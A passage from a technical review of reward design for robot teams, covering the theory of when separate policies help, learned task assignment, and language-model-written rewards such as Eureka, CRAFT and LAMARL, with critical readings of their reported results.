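Theorem 3.2 uses the same idea in reverse. Replacing every robot's row with the team's average row keeps each column's total and makes its entries equal, so no task score falls. Under the conditions of Theorem 3.3, the best result comes from putting the whole constant on one task, which identical robots can do by all working on it.

Theorem 3.1 doesn't quite cover the two-room example with the inner maximum, because a minimum doesn't rise when only the higher of the two scores rises. Amir and colleagues directly calculated the gains for all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum.

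Many rewards are easier to check because they score a task as a sum of g(r_ij) over the robots. Such a score is Schur-convex when g is convex and Schur-concave when g is concave. A designer could therefore score a task by summing each robot's effort raised to a power t. Powers above 1 favour concentrating effort, and powers between 0 and 1 favour spreading it across robots.

The same analysis applies to two well-known test problems. In a team version of the Colonel Blotto game, several colonels divide their troops over battlefields and win a field if their combined force there is larger than the enemy's. Because only the total counts, colonels gain nothing by using different plans. Different plans would help if troops under one colonel fought better than the same number split between two, provided the best shared plan covered more than one field.

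In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect items by standing on them. If each item needs only one agent, four identical agents collect one item per step because they all go to the same place, while four agents that differ can collect four. If each item needs two agents, the identical agents still collect one item per step, while the agents that differ can collect two.

### What simulated teams learned

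The theorems compare the best possible allocations, but learners may never find them. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams in simulation, some with a separate neural network for each agent and others with one network shared by all agents. They measured the gain as the return of the teams with separate networks minus the return of those with a shared one.

The simplest test was a matrix game with four agents and four tasks, in which the agents observed nothing and chose their efforts once. In *goal capture*, the agents moved around a plane, and their efforts depended on how close they were to each goal. In *tag*, two learning chasers pursued two scripted runners among obstacles, and a chaser's effort towards a runner was 1 if it had caught that runner and 0 otherwise. Each learned gain below is a mean over nine training runs.

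| Outer and inner operator | Matrix game, divisible effort: predicted | Learned | Matrix game, all-or-nothing effort: predicted and learned | Goal capture | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of maxima | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.21 | 3.47 |
| Mean of maxima | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Minimum of means | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| Maximum of maxima | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
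| The other five combinations | 0 | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.00 |

Goal capture has divisible effort, and its clearly positive gains are in the two rows where the theory predicts them. Tag has all-or-nothing effort, and its positive gains are in the three rows predicted for that case. The sizes of the gains don't carry over from the matrix game, since agents that move through space collect rewards over many steps. The tag result for the mean of maxima is also weak. Its gain of 0.36 has a standard deviation of 1.44 across runs, so separate networks probably didn't help in every run.

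In goal capture with the minimum of maxima, agents that shared a network all drove to the midpoint between the goals. Agents with separate networks went to one goal each but swung wide of the direct route. They probably did so because effort compares an agent's distance to one goal with its distances to all of them, so an agent can raise its effort towards its own goal by moving away from the other one.

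The theory rules out negative gains, but some teams with separate networks did worse than teams with a shared one. With eight agents and eight tasks, the gain averaged −0.75 when the reward required everyone to choose the same task. Agreement is almost automatic with a shared network, but each separate network had to learn it independently. Amir and colleagues say that more training moves these values towards zero. A robot team with a limited training budget would still do worse, so separate networks are a poor default when the reward doesn't favour specialists.

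In a larger version of tag, with eight chasers and three runners, the gain was 1.24 for the minimum of maxima and 0.11 for the minimum of means. Three other combinations, used as controls, all gave negative gains.

Most practical rewards have terms that don't fit the two-step formula. Amir and colleagues tested such a mixture in a football drill where two learners had to score while a scripted defender chased the ball. The reward combined the usual football terms with a two-step term for attending to the ball and to the defender. The gain was 1.76 with the minimum of maxima and 1.18 with the mean of maxima. It was close to zero in the two control conditions, so football alone gave separate networks little or no advantage. Learners that shared a network either both went for the ball or both went for the defender. The result is encouraging for designers, but it comes from only one drill.

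### Searching for a reward that favours specialists

Amir and colleagues also built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that looks for rewards under which separate networks have the largest advantage. It needs a simulator whose reward has adjustable parameters θ, and it repeats these steps:

1. Run a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network under the current reward.
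2. Subtract the second team's return from the first's to get the gain.
3. Work out how a small change in θ would alter the gain, by differentiating through the whole simulated run, and move θ a little in the direction that raises it.
4. Train both teams further with an ordinary MARL algorithm.

The designer can set how often the algorithm updates the reward and the agents. Reversing the direction in step 3 makes the algorithm search for rewards under which a shared network is good enough.

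The researchers tested HetGPS on goal capture with *softmax* operators, which are weighted averages whose weights depend on a number τ. At τ = 0 the operator is the plain mean, a large positive τ brings it close to the maximum, and a large negative τ brings it close to the minimum. Starting from plain means, HetGPS raised τ for the inner operator and lowered it for the outer one, as the theory recommends. It did the same when started from the wrong values, −5 for the inner operator and 5 for the outer. After 100 million simulation steps, τ averaged about 23 for the inner operator and −17 for the outer over three runs. A second family of operators, based on powers, led to the same pattern.

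These results may appear to be stronger independent support for the theory than they are, because the search adjusted only two numbers, in operators that Amir and colleagues had chosen because their curvature was easy to control. HetGPS would be more useful where no theorem applies, but it isn't guaranteed to settle on an answer, and it needs a differentiable simulator. Many robot simulators aren't differentiable because contacts between objects cause abrupt changes. Amir and colleagues suggest other search methods for such cases but didn't test them.

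### One network, several roles

Agents that share a network can still behave differently if they observe different things. Amir and colleagues showed this in goal capture by giving each agent a range sensor to detect others nearby. As they increased the sensor's range, the gain from separate networks shrank, because agents with the same network could now see each other and head for different goals.

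The theorems are about behaviour, so they still apply here. The reward already favoured a division of labour, and the sensor let the shared network achieve it. With the same reward, robots with poor sensors could therefore need separate networks, while robots with good sensors could share one. Adding each robot's number to its observations is another simple way to let a shared network assign roles.

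However, roles that depend on observations may be fragile on real robots. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok examined this in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced HetGPPO, a method that trains a separate policy for each robot and lets neighbouring robots exchange learned messages. In simulation and on physical robots, they found that HetGPPO could learn tasks on which shared policies failed. Where a shared policy produced different roles, HetGPPO was more robust to noise. If two robots tell their roles apart by small differences in what they sense, a noisy reading may give both the same role.

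### Robots with different bodies

The theorems assume that every robot has the same total effort and that both operators are *symmetric*. For the inner operator, symmetry means that swapping two robots' efforts on a task leaves the task's score unchanged. Neither assumption holds for a lifter and a carrier. The lifter can raise a crate with one unit of effort, but the carrier can't. Amir and colleagues note that different behaviour is often trivially necessary in such teams. The designer then has to get each robot to learn the role that suits it.

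In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated search team of three robots. Two were *holonomic*, so they could move in any direction without turning first, like a drone. The third had a *differential drive*, so it steered by turning its two wheels at different speeds and couldn't move sideways. The holonomic robots could detect targets up to 3 metres away, and the third only up to 1.5 metres. The team had to find three targets in a 10-by-10-metre square, and a target counted as covered once a robot came within 1.5 metres of it.

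Each robot received its own reward, with up to four terms:

- a term for the change in its distance to the nearest target
- 10 points for covering a target
- −8 points for a collision
- a bonus for sending messages unlike those of the other robots.

The last term adds 0.1 × (1 − Γ²) for each of the other robots, where Γ is the cosine of the angle between the two robots' message vectors. The term is largest when the vectors are perpendicular. Calzolari and colleagues hoped that this would stop the robots from sending each other redundant information.

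They trained the team under four schemes, adding one term at a time, and tested each in 200 simulated environments for 100 steps. A safety filter scaled back any movement that it predicted would cause a collision.

| Scheme | Terms in the reward | Targets found, out of three | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Distance | Very few | No stable pattern |
| R2 | Distance and targets | Usually one or two | Uneven |
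| R3 | Distance, targets and collisions | Usually one or two | Uneven, with clearer roles than under R2 |
| R4 | All four | Usually one or two | Nearly even |

Robots trained with R4 earned the highest total reward, but this doesn't show that R4 was the best scheme. The message bonus is never negative, so it raises the total even if the robots search no better. With two partners, a robot can earn up to 0.2 points per step from this bonus, or 20 points over 100 steps, which is as much as the bonus for two targets.

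The number of targets found is a fairer measure, and the large improvement in it came from adding the target bonus. The message bonus spread the work more evenly and made the results less variable, but the typical team still missed at least one target. Robots specialised more under R2 and R3, but they didn't clearly find more targets than robots that shared the work evenly.

R1 may have failed because of the distance term. As printed, the formula subtracts the previous distance from the current one, so a robot earns reward for moving away from the nearest target. Calzolari and colleagues say the term should encourage robots to approach, so the sign may be a misprint. Even with the sign corrected, a robot would have little reason to look for a second target. It would lose as much reward by leaving the first target as it would gain by approaching the next one, as long as the first still counted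 as the nearest.

### Matching robots to tasks fairly

Teams of robots with different skills also need a way to decide which robot does which job. In *DISPATCH*, Liu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) studied teams in which each robot has to find and serve one task. Their reward steers the robots towards an assignment that is fair to the tasks, so that none is served very poorly.

Each robot i has a *preference* for each task j, which is the speed at which it can do that task's work. The value of sending the robot there is

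u_ji = α^d × preference_ji

where d is the distance between them and α is 0.97. Distance therefore counts for little. The largest map was 3.2 units wide, and a trip of that length lowers the value by only about 9 per cent.

The best assignment is the one that maximises

Σ_j w_j log(u_j)

where u_j is the value task j gets from its robot and w_j is the task's importance. Economists know this as the *Eisenberg–Gale* objective. The logarithm makes improvements to a badly served task count for more than equal improvements to a well served one.

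Suppose robot A would achieve a value of 0.9 on task 1 or 0.5 on task 2, while robot B would achieve 0.5 or 0.2. Sending A to task 1 and B to task 2 gives a total of 1.1, against 1.0 for the opposite assignment. But a sum of logarithms with equal weights is highest when the product of the values is highest, and the product is 0.18 for the first assignment and 0.25 for the second. Maximizing that sum therefore means sending A to task 2 and B to task 1, so that both tasks get 0.5. In Amir and colleagues' terms, this sum is a Schur-concave outer operator.

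At the start of each training episode, a central program with full information calculates this assignment. Each robot loses reward in proportion to its distance from its assigned task and gets a bonus on arrival. It also earns reward for work done, for completing the task and for discovering new tasks early, and loses reward for collisions. The team reward is the sum of all the robots' rewards. After training, the robots work without the central program, using only what they sense and what others tell them.

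Liu and colleagues compared the learned policies with three central planners that had full information. One used the Eisenberg–Gale objective, another maximised total preference and ignored distance, and the third minimised the longest trip. They measured fairness with *Jain's index*, which is 1 when every task gets value in proportion to its importance and falls as the shares become less proportional.

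| Method | Time, 7 robots | Distance, 7 robots | Jain's index, 7 robots | Time, 15 robots | Distance, 15 robots | Jain's index, 15 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies | 2.75 | 10.50 | 0.76 | 3.01 | 26.19 | 0.72 |
| Eisenberg–Gale planner | 3.03 | 10.01 | 0.76 | 3.10 | 25.25 | 0.73 |
| Highest total preference | 6.65 | 10.13 | 0.64 | 6.14 | 24.9 | 0.57 |
| Shortest longest trip | 7.07 | 9.92 | 0.66 | 6.77 | 25.4 | 0.57 |

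The learned policies were almost as fair as the planner they had learned from, and they finished slightly sooner but travelled a little further. The policies and that planner both took at most about half as long as the other two planners, probably because a team finishes only when its slowest task does. If both tasks in the example above need one unit of work and travel takes no time, the fairer assignment takes 2 units of time and the one with the higher total takes 5, because robot B works at a speed of 0.2.

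The learned policies still fell further behind the Eisenberg–Gale planner as teams grew. Liu and colleagues measured this gap as *regret*, the planner's objective value minus the robots'. It rose from 0.08 with three robots to 3.99 with seven and 9.88 with 15. With three robots, the learned policies were also only slightly fairer than the planner for total preference, scoring 0.83 against 0.81 on Jain's index.

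### One policy for each class of robot

DISPATCH specifies during training which task each robot should take. In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024) instead gave the whole team one shared reward and let the robots learn their roles. Their algorithm, Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Proximal Policy Optimization (MAH-PPO), learns one policy for each *class* of robot, meaning robots with the same sensors and possible actions. Robots in a class learn from one another's experience, and different classes can have entirely different inputs and actions. The method uses centralised training with decentralised execution.

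The robots also learn to send each other short binary messages, which they need because no class of robot can do the job alone. In a simulated game called Predator-Capture-Prey, *perception* robots can see nearby prey but can't catch it, and *action* robots can catch it but have no sensors for finding it. FireCommander is a harder game in which perception robots have to find a spreading fire before action robots can put it out.

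Seraj and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones that let agents communicate but weren't designed for teams with different classes of agent. They trained those methods with a shared reward and again with individual rewards. The smallest version of each game had three robots on a 5 × 5 grid, and the largest version of Predator-Capture-Prey had ten on a 20 × 20 grid.

The earlier methods did better with the shared reward in the small games. Seraj and colleagues suggest that individual rewards led the robots to learn behavior that benefited their own class at the team's expense. In the larger games, the same methods did better with individual rewards, possibly because credit assignment is harder with more robots. Individual rewards may also have helped the perception robots learn to find the prey first and then report it.

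MAH-PPO used the shared reward throughout and needed fewer steps than the earlier methods in games of every size. In the small games, the improvement ranged from about 6 per cent to 708 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or to 1,131 per cent according to its results section.

Separate policies for each class can't fully explain this result. The team trained the same network with its own earlier algorithm, which also used the shared reward, and MAH-PPO improved on it by 24 to 1,166 per cent, so the choice of training algorithm mattered a great deal. Isolating the effect of the class policies would require comparing MAH-PPO with a version that differs only in using one policy for all classes.

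Learning in stages also made the shared reward easier to use. Robots trained from scratch on the medium version of Predator-Capture-Prey needed about 15 million training samples to finish in fewer than 20 steps. A team that had first learned the small version needed about 3 million, though this figure appears to exclude the earlier training. Starting small probably helps because a few robots on a small grid find the prey by chance more often, so the shared reward more often gives a useful signal about what they did right.

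Seraj and colleagues then ran the small version of FireCommander on three physical robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. One perception robot found the fire and sent the fire's location to the action robot, which couldn't sense the fire itself. The action robot drove there and put it out. The fire was simulated, and the robots had learned only in simulation. The team left training on physical robots to future work because it can take very many samples.

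## Rewards for robot teams written by language models

In the cases so far, people wrote the reward functions, including the weights that set the penalty for a collision relative to the reward for finding a target. A reward function is usually a short piece of code, which large language models can write. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to write rewards, at first mainly for single robots and then for teams.

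### Eureka: write, train and revise

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy on each and scored the policy with a separate measure of success, such as whether a simulated hand had turned a cup. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, its score and a record of how each term of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. A search ran for five rounds and trained up to 80 policies.

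Recording each reward term separately is useful because a score alone doesn't show the cause of a failure. If the term for reaching an object stays flat throughout training, it probably needs rewriting.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. But a person still has to define a measure of success beforehand, which Eureka needs to choose between candidate rewards.

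### The four modules of CRAFT

Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CRAFT*, a paper they later revised, used language models to train pairs of robots. Two arms that have to lift a pot together must each reach a handle and grip it before either can contribute to the lift. CRAFT therefore splits the task into subtasks and writes a reward for each. It has four modules:

1. *Curriculum generation.* A language model writes three candidate lists of subtasks and then merges them into one list of at most five. It describes each subtask in terms of quantities that the simulator can measure, such as the distance from each arm to its handle.
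2. *Reward generation.* A language model writes the reward for a subtask as a sum of named terms. Its prompt includes an example reward written by a person and helper functions that return quantities such as the pot's height.
3. *Policy evaluation.* After training, a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, receives snapshots of the robots and a list of their positions. It classifies the attempt as a success or a failure and gives reasons.
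4. *Reward refinement.* After a failure, a vision-language model receives the reward, the reasons for the failure and graphs of each term during training. It writes up to three pieces of advice, and a language model rewrites the code accordingly.

CRAFT revises the reward for a subtask up to three times. If every version fails, a language model picks the best of the resulting policies and training continues with the next subtask. Each new subtask starts from the policy learned in the previous one, so arms that can already grip the handles don't have to relearn this.

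The robots share one policy, learned with centralised training and decentralised execution. The language model is prompted to write a reward for the team rather than for a single agent, so both robots receive the same reward value.

### Revising the reward for lifting a pot

In one subtask, two arms had to raise a pot 5 cm while keeping it level. CRAFT had revised the reward once, but the pot still never reached that height. The graphs showed that the lift term was too weak compared with the balance term. The next revision raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, lowered the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and stopped squaring the pot's height. The table shows the effect on the lift term, where h is the pot's height in metres.

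| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lift term | 80 × h² | 200 × h |
| Value at 1 cm | 0.008 | 2 |
| Value at 5 cm | 0.2 | 10 |
| Weight on balance | 2 | 1 |

A pot standing on the table is already level, so the arms could earn the balance reward without lifting anything. Suppose the balance term is a weighting factor times the cosine of the pot's tilt, which is 1 for a level pot. Under the old reward, the arms earned 2 for leaving the pot where it was. Raising it to 5 cm added 0.2, but tilting it by 26 degrees subtracted 0.2. Two arms that are still learning seldom lift at the same speed, which tilts the pot, so they had little incentive to lift it. Under the new reward, the same lift adds 10 and the same tilt subtracts 0.1. CRAFT then scales the total reward, which doesn't change the proportions between the terms.

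With h in metres, squaring also meant that the first centimetre of the lift earned only 0.008, so a small upward movement made by chance gave the learner almost no signal. Without the square, every centimetre earns 2. The arms trained on the new reward reached the required height.

The human-written example in the prompt already had a lift term proportional to height, and it gave no reward for height when the pot tilted by more than 30 degrees. The revision therefore brought the reward closer to that example. However, arms trained on the example alone succeeded at the full task less than 10 per cent of the time.

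### Success rates in simulation

Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on three simulated tasks. In *gate*, two four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate without colliding. In *seesaw*, one four-legged robot had to climb a seesaw to a platform while the other kept it balanced. In *lift*, two arms had to raise a pot above 10 cm without tilting it more than 30 degrees.

Choi and colleagues compared CRAFT with the reward that came with each environment, with Eureka, and with *CurricuLLM*, by Ryu, Liao and colleagues (2024), a method for single robots. CurricuLLM also divides a task into subtasks and writes rewards for them, but it doesn't revise a reward after a failure. The comparison also included CRAFT's final rewards without the subtasks. Choi and colleagues ran each method five times and reported only the best three trials. The table gives the mean success rate of those three, in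 per cent.

| Training method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's own reward | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Human-written example reward | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards, no subtasks | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| CurricuLLM | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Eureka | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

Leaving out the two worst trials hides how often a method fails. Two of CRAFT's five seesaw trials produced policies that never succeeded, and its average success rate over all five was about 36 per cent. Only one of CurricuLLM's five lift trials had any success, and its average was about 15 per cent.

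CRAFT still leads on seesaw and lift when all five trials count. Eureka's lift policies succeeded 8, 12, 24, 48 and 52 per cent of the time, averaging 29 per cent. CRAFT's lift average would be 57 per cent even if its two omitted trials had scored zero. On seesaw, Eureka's average over five trials can't exceed the 15 per cent it reached in its best three.

Eureka's mean was 5 points higher than CRAFT's on the gate task, but CRAFT's trials had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so neither method is clearly better there. Passing through a gate may not need many intermediate skills. In a separate test on this task, Choi and colleagues revised the reward without using subtasks, and average success rose from zero to about 60 per cent after five revisions.

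Lifting the pot required both subtasks and revised rewards. With CRAFT's final rewards, the arms had a success rate of only 8 per cent when they had to learn the whole task at once. CurricuLLM, which used subtasks but didn't revise its rewards, reached 25 per cent.

The comparison with Eureka was uneven. Choi and colleagues limited Eureka to nine trained policies per search, instead of the original 80, to match CRAFT's training budget, and the full search might have done better. But Eureka had the advantage of choosing its rewards using the true success rate, while CRAFT relied on a model's judgement.

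Eureka's arms also lifted the pot in strange ways, twisting beside it and sometimes raising it through accidental contact rather than a stable grip. These lifts could still count as successes because the test checked only height and tilt. *RDA* (2026), a paper on another system for writing rewards, attributes such errors to Eureka's feedback, which contains numbers but no images. CRAFT's arms learned to grip the handles first and usually lifted the pot more naturally. Choi and colleagues expect such movements to transfer better to real arms, but they didn't test the lift on hardware.

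### Errors by the visual judge

CRAFT depends on a vision-language model to decide when a policy is good enough. Choi and colleagues checked its decisions on 35 attempts at the final tasks:

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 7 | 5 |
| Actual failure | 0 | 23 |

The model accepted none of the 23 failures, but it rejected five of the 12 successes. Rejecting a good policy is the safer error here because it wastes a training run and CRAFT can still return to that policy later, while accepting a bad one would carry a faulty skill into every later subtask. However, the sample of failures is small. A judge that wrongly accepted one failure in ten would still have about a 9 per cent chance of accepting none of the 23.

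The check also covered only final tasks, which have exact success criteria, whereas intermediate subtasks can be vaguer. For one subtask of the seesaw task, the prompt included an instruction not to be too strict. The subtask's description placed the second robot at a height of 1.0, but its recorded height never exceeded 0.74, and the model accepted the attempt. The required height was probably a mistake, because the robot was standing at the low end of the seesaw. The leniency did no harm here, but it could let a real failure through in other cases.

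Choi and colleagues also found that the model relied more on the list of positions than on the images. It may therefore miss visible problems that the positions don't capture, such as an awkward grip.

### The test on a Go1 and a Go2

For the hardware test, Choi and colleagues ran a gate policy on two commercial four-legged robots, a Unitree Go1 and a Unitree Go2. They had trained the policy only in simulation, on a model of the Go2. A motion-capture system gave each robot the positions and orientations of both. In the published trajectory, one robot goes through the gate while the other waits.

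The robots succeeded in 65 per cent of 20 runs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 43 to 82 per cent. That interval includes CRAFT's average of 78 per cent on the simulated gate, so the test is too small to estimate the sim-to-real gap precisely.

The two robots differ in body and low-level control, so the team was heterogeneous in a narrow sense. The Go1 had trouble walking forward at low commanded speeds, so the researchers multiplied the speed commands the policy produced for it by a larger factor, which they chose by hand. The language model didn't have to deal with the difference when it wrote the reward.

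Both robots also had the same kinds of observations and actions, and they shared a policy and a team reward. The test therefore doesn't show whether a language model can write a good reward for robots with different abilities, such as a drone and a wheeled carrier.

The two robots in the simulated seesaw task are closer to a team of different robots, because the subtasks give them different jobs. But they have identical bodies, so each could do either job.

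### LAMARL: thirty robots forming letters

*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with a much larger team of thirty identical simulated robots. The robots had to spread evenly over a target shape, such as a letter of the alphabet, without colliding. Each could sense only nearby robots and nearby parts of the shape.

The model wrote a simple reward. A robot receives 1 if it is inside the shape, isn't colliding with a neighbour and has finished exploring the unoccupied space around it. Otherwise it receives 0, with no credit for partial progress.

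The model therefore also wrote a *prior policy*, a simple controller that pulls robots into the shape, pushes them apart and matches their movement to that of their neighbours. During training, each robot learns to maximise

Q − α(a − a_prior)²

where Q is the estimated long-run return, a is the robot's action, a_prior is the action the simple controller would choose, and α sets how strongly the robot should imitate it. The squared term costs the robot more the further it departs from the controller.

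Zhu and colleagues compared LAMARL with a controller designed by experts and with robots that learned from a hand-written reward. Over 26 letters, coverage (the fraction of the shape's cells that the robots occupied) averaged 0.584 for LAMARL, 0.582 for the expert controller and 0.563 for the hand-written reward. LAMARL did a little worse than the expert controller on some shapes, including "L" and "T". They attribute this to the simple reward, which is less effective in narrow passages and around corners. They also ran the methods on eight physical robots, which formed uniform shapes without collisions when using LAMARL.

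These results don't show that the model wrote a better reward than the researchers did, because LAMARL's robots also had a prior policy to imitate and the robots with the hand-written reward didn't. For the letter "R", Zhu and colleagues also trained robots on the model's reward without the prior policy. These robots' spacing settled at an unevenness of 0.15 (lower is better), compared with 0.11 with the prior policy and 0.13 for the hand-written reward on the same letter in the main comparison. The prior policy also cut training for "R" from 1,360 episodes to 720, so the prior policy accounted for much of the benefit.

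The model also needed considerable help from people. Zhu and colleagues gave it basic functions to use and a series of questions to guide its analysis of the task. They asked it for a policy and reward 200 times under each condition and counted how often its code matched the logic of a version they had judged correct.

| What the prompt contained | Usable code |
|---|---|
| Basic functions and guiding questions | 68.5% |
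| Basic functions only | 40.0% |
| Guiding questions only | 2.5% |
| Neither | 1.0% |

Other researchers have tried this approach with teams. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing parts of model-written rewards, cites work on robots that handle objects together and on platoons of vehicles.

### Is reward engineering ending?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, January 2026) argues that hand-written rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. Its strongest argument concerns teams that change. Reward weights that work for two robots may fail for 20, and an engineer then has to tune them again. An instruction such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies to a team of any size. If a language model can turn that instruction into code for each new team, check how the robots behave and repair the code when they exploit it, nobody has to tune the weights by hand. Managers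 could also read and approve the instruction more easily than a page of code.

Su and colleagues rely mainly on results from single-agent systems such as Eureka, and they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents remain limited. They propose five experiments to test their argument, including one with teams of up to 50 agents, but don't report results from any of them. They expect that in the near term engineers will refine rewards that language models have drafted.

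CRAFT provides some of the missing evidence that language models can take over much of the trial and error in reward design. It diagnosed and repaired the pot-lifting reward without an engineer choosing new weights. It also succeeded on tasks where the environments' own rewards almost always failed.

The evidence doesn't support replacing engineers altogether. People wrote CRAFT's helper functions and example reward, and LAMARL rarely produced usable code without human-written basic functions. Each new kind of robot or task may need new functions, so engineers have shifted some of their work from writing the reward to writing material for the prompt.

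The pot example also shows a weakness in the argument about human approval. The instruction "Lift the pot and keep it level" describes both the reward that failed and the one that worked. The two rewards differed in two weights and in whether a term was squared, so a manager who read only the instruction couldn't have told them apart. Someone still has to inspect the code or test the robots' behaviour.

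There is also little evidence about larger teams. CRAFT used two robots. LAMARL used 30, but its reward is based on each robot's own surroundings, so it avoids the credit assignment problem that Su and colleagues give as a main reason hand-written rewards fail.

A more restricted use of language models may be easier to trust. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, let the models adjust a reward only within limits set by people. The training reward is the original team reward plus a potential-based shaping term of strength β. The potential is a weighted sum,

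Φ(s) = Σ_k w_k φ_k(s)

Each φ_k measures something that people chose in advance, such as progress towards food or how well the agents divide up the targets. One model diagnoses problems in training, and another proposes the strength β and the weights w_k. The system then briefly trains copies of the team, some with the proposed changes and one without. It adopts a proposal only if the copy trained with it does better on the original reward and the gain is stable.

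Because Φ may also depend on past events, such as failed attempts to collect food, Wu and colleagues don't claim the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping. They report better results than with fixed shaping, but only in grid-based foraging games with two or three agents.

### Rewards for different robots and for people

A limited search of papers from 2026 found no study in which a language model writes separate rewards for different types of robot, though such studies may exist. CRAFT, LAMARL and LLM-ALSO don't use a language model to balance the rewards of robots with different abilities.

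For behaviour around people, there is Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*. They had a language model write rewards for a simulated robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre area with up to 20 pedestrians. To avoid training a full policy for every candidate, EvoNav filters them in three stages:

1. It checks whether each candidate reward ranks recorded journeys in the same order as a set of simple rules. The rules put success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions.
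2. It trains small policies briefly on the candidates and has the model revise the rewards.
3. It trains full policies and revises the rewards up to three more times.

Zhao and colleagues compared the result with a hand-written reward and with rewards from two other automated methods, Eureka and CARD. All four used the same kind of policy network. *Intrusion* is the share of time the robot spends in the predicted future positions of pedestrians. The table gives results for pedestrians who vary in size and speed and may change their goals.

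| Reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion | Average closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.18 | 0.44 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.26 | 0.44 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.20 | 0.42 |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.71 | 0.42 |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal more often and hit fewer people than the robot with the hand-written reward, but it intruded on people's paths almost twice as much. With more predictable pedestrians, intrusion nearly tripled, from 3.06 to 8.89. Eureka's reward, also written by a language model, did worse than the hand-written one on success, collisions and intrusion.

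Zhao and colleagues treat intrusion as a secondary measure, and the rules in EvoNav's first stage don't include it. They say that the new reward makes the robot stay farther from groups of people, but the robot's average closest distance to a person was slightly smaller than before.

The simulated pedestrians react to one another but not to the robot. When the robot cuts across someone's path, that person never slows down or steps aside, so the simulation can't show how much the robot would inconvenience real people while achieving its higher success rate.

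## Warehouse vehicles and human pickers trained on a shared task

The navigating robot in EvoNav treats people as obstacles, but robots in many warehouses need people to take each item off the shelf and load it. A reward for such a team has to bring robots and people to the same place at the same time. The reward also affects how hard the people work, even if the designer didn't consider this.

### A manager, workers and a route planner

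*Order picking* means collecting the items that customers have ordered. Each order consists of *order lines*, each naming an item and a quantity, and warehouses measure their *pick rate* in order lines per hour. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) used multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) to train simulated vehicles and simulated human pickers to pick orders together. The researchers came from the University of Edinburgh and Dematic, which builds warehouse systems.

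In the main setting, each vehicle has an order and drives to the shelves that hold its items. At each shelf, a picker has to load the item. After the last item, the vehicle takes the order to a delivery station. Neither can complete an order alone, because vehicles can't pick items and pickers don't transport them.

The simulated warehouse that the researchers call "large" has 1,276 item locations, which is a lot of options for a learner to explore. Krnjaic and colleagues therefore split each decision into three levels:

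1. A manager policy sends each free worker to a zone, such as an aisle.
2. The worker's own policy chooses an item location within that zone.
3. A standard path-planning algorithm called A* finds the shortest route and moves the worker along it.

The manager and the workers learn together, while the path planner stays fixed. The researchers also *masked*, or removed, choices they considered clearly poor. A vehicle can go only to items in its own order. A picker can go only where a vehicle is heading and no other picker is already on the way. Masking speeds up learning, but it also stops a picker from walking ahead to wait where the next vehicle will probably stop, as an experienced worker might.

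### Paying for items, orders and time

The reward has few terms:

- A picker earns 0.1 for each item loaded onto a vehicle.
- A vehicle earns 0.1 for each item it receives and another 0.1 for delivering the order.
- Every worker loses 0.01 per time step.

A vehicle with a five-item order earns 0.5 for the items and 0.1 for the delivery. If the order takes 40 steps, the time penalty is 0.4 and the vehicle nets +0.2. If it takes 70 steps, the penalty is 0.7 and the vehicle nets −0.1. The vehicle loses 0.01 per step even when standing still, so a negative total doesn't teach it to refuse slow orders.

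None of these terms is the pick rate, but together they come close to it. Each training episode has 80 orders and ends when the team has completed them all. With five lines per order, the workers together always earn 80 points for items and 8 for deliveries. In the large warehouse, eight pickers and 16 vehicles lose 0.24 points per step between them, so if the episode lasts T steps, the team's total is

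88 − 0.24T

The only way to raise this total is to finish sooner, which also raises the pick rate. Rewarding the workers for each item gives them much earlier feedback than rewarding them only for the finished batch. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), which compares learning algorithms on a simpler simulated warehouse, reports that the algorithms' default settings failed when rewards were sparse.

The match is less exact for an individual worker, who maximises their own discounted return rather than the team's total. Suppose vehicles are waiting at two items. Picker A is 5 steps from the first item and 15 from the second, while picker B is 10 steps from the first and 30 from the second. The team does best if A takes the second item and B the first, because both vehicles then have their items within 15 steps. But taking the first item earns A the 0.1 reward ten steps sooner and leaves B to walk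 30 steps to the second.

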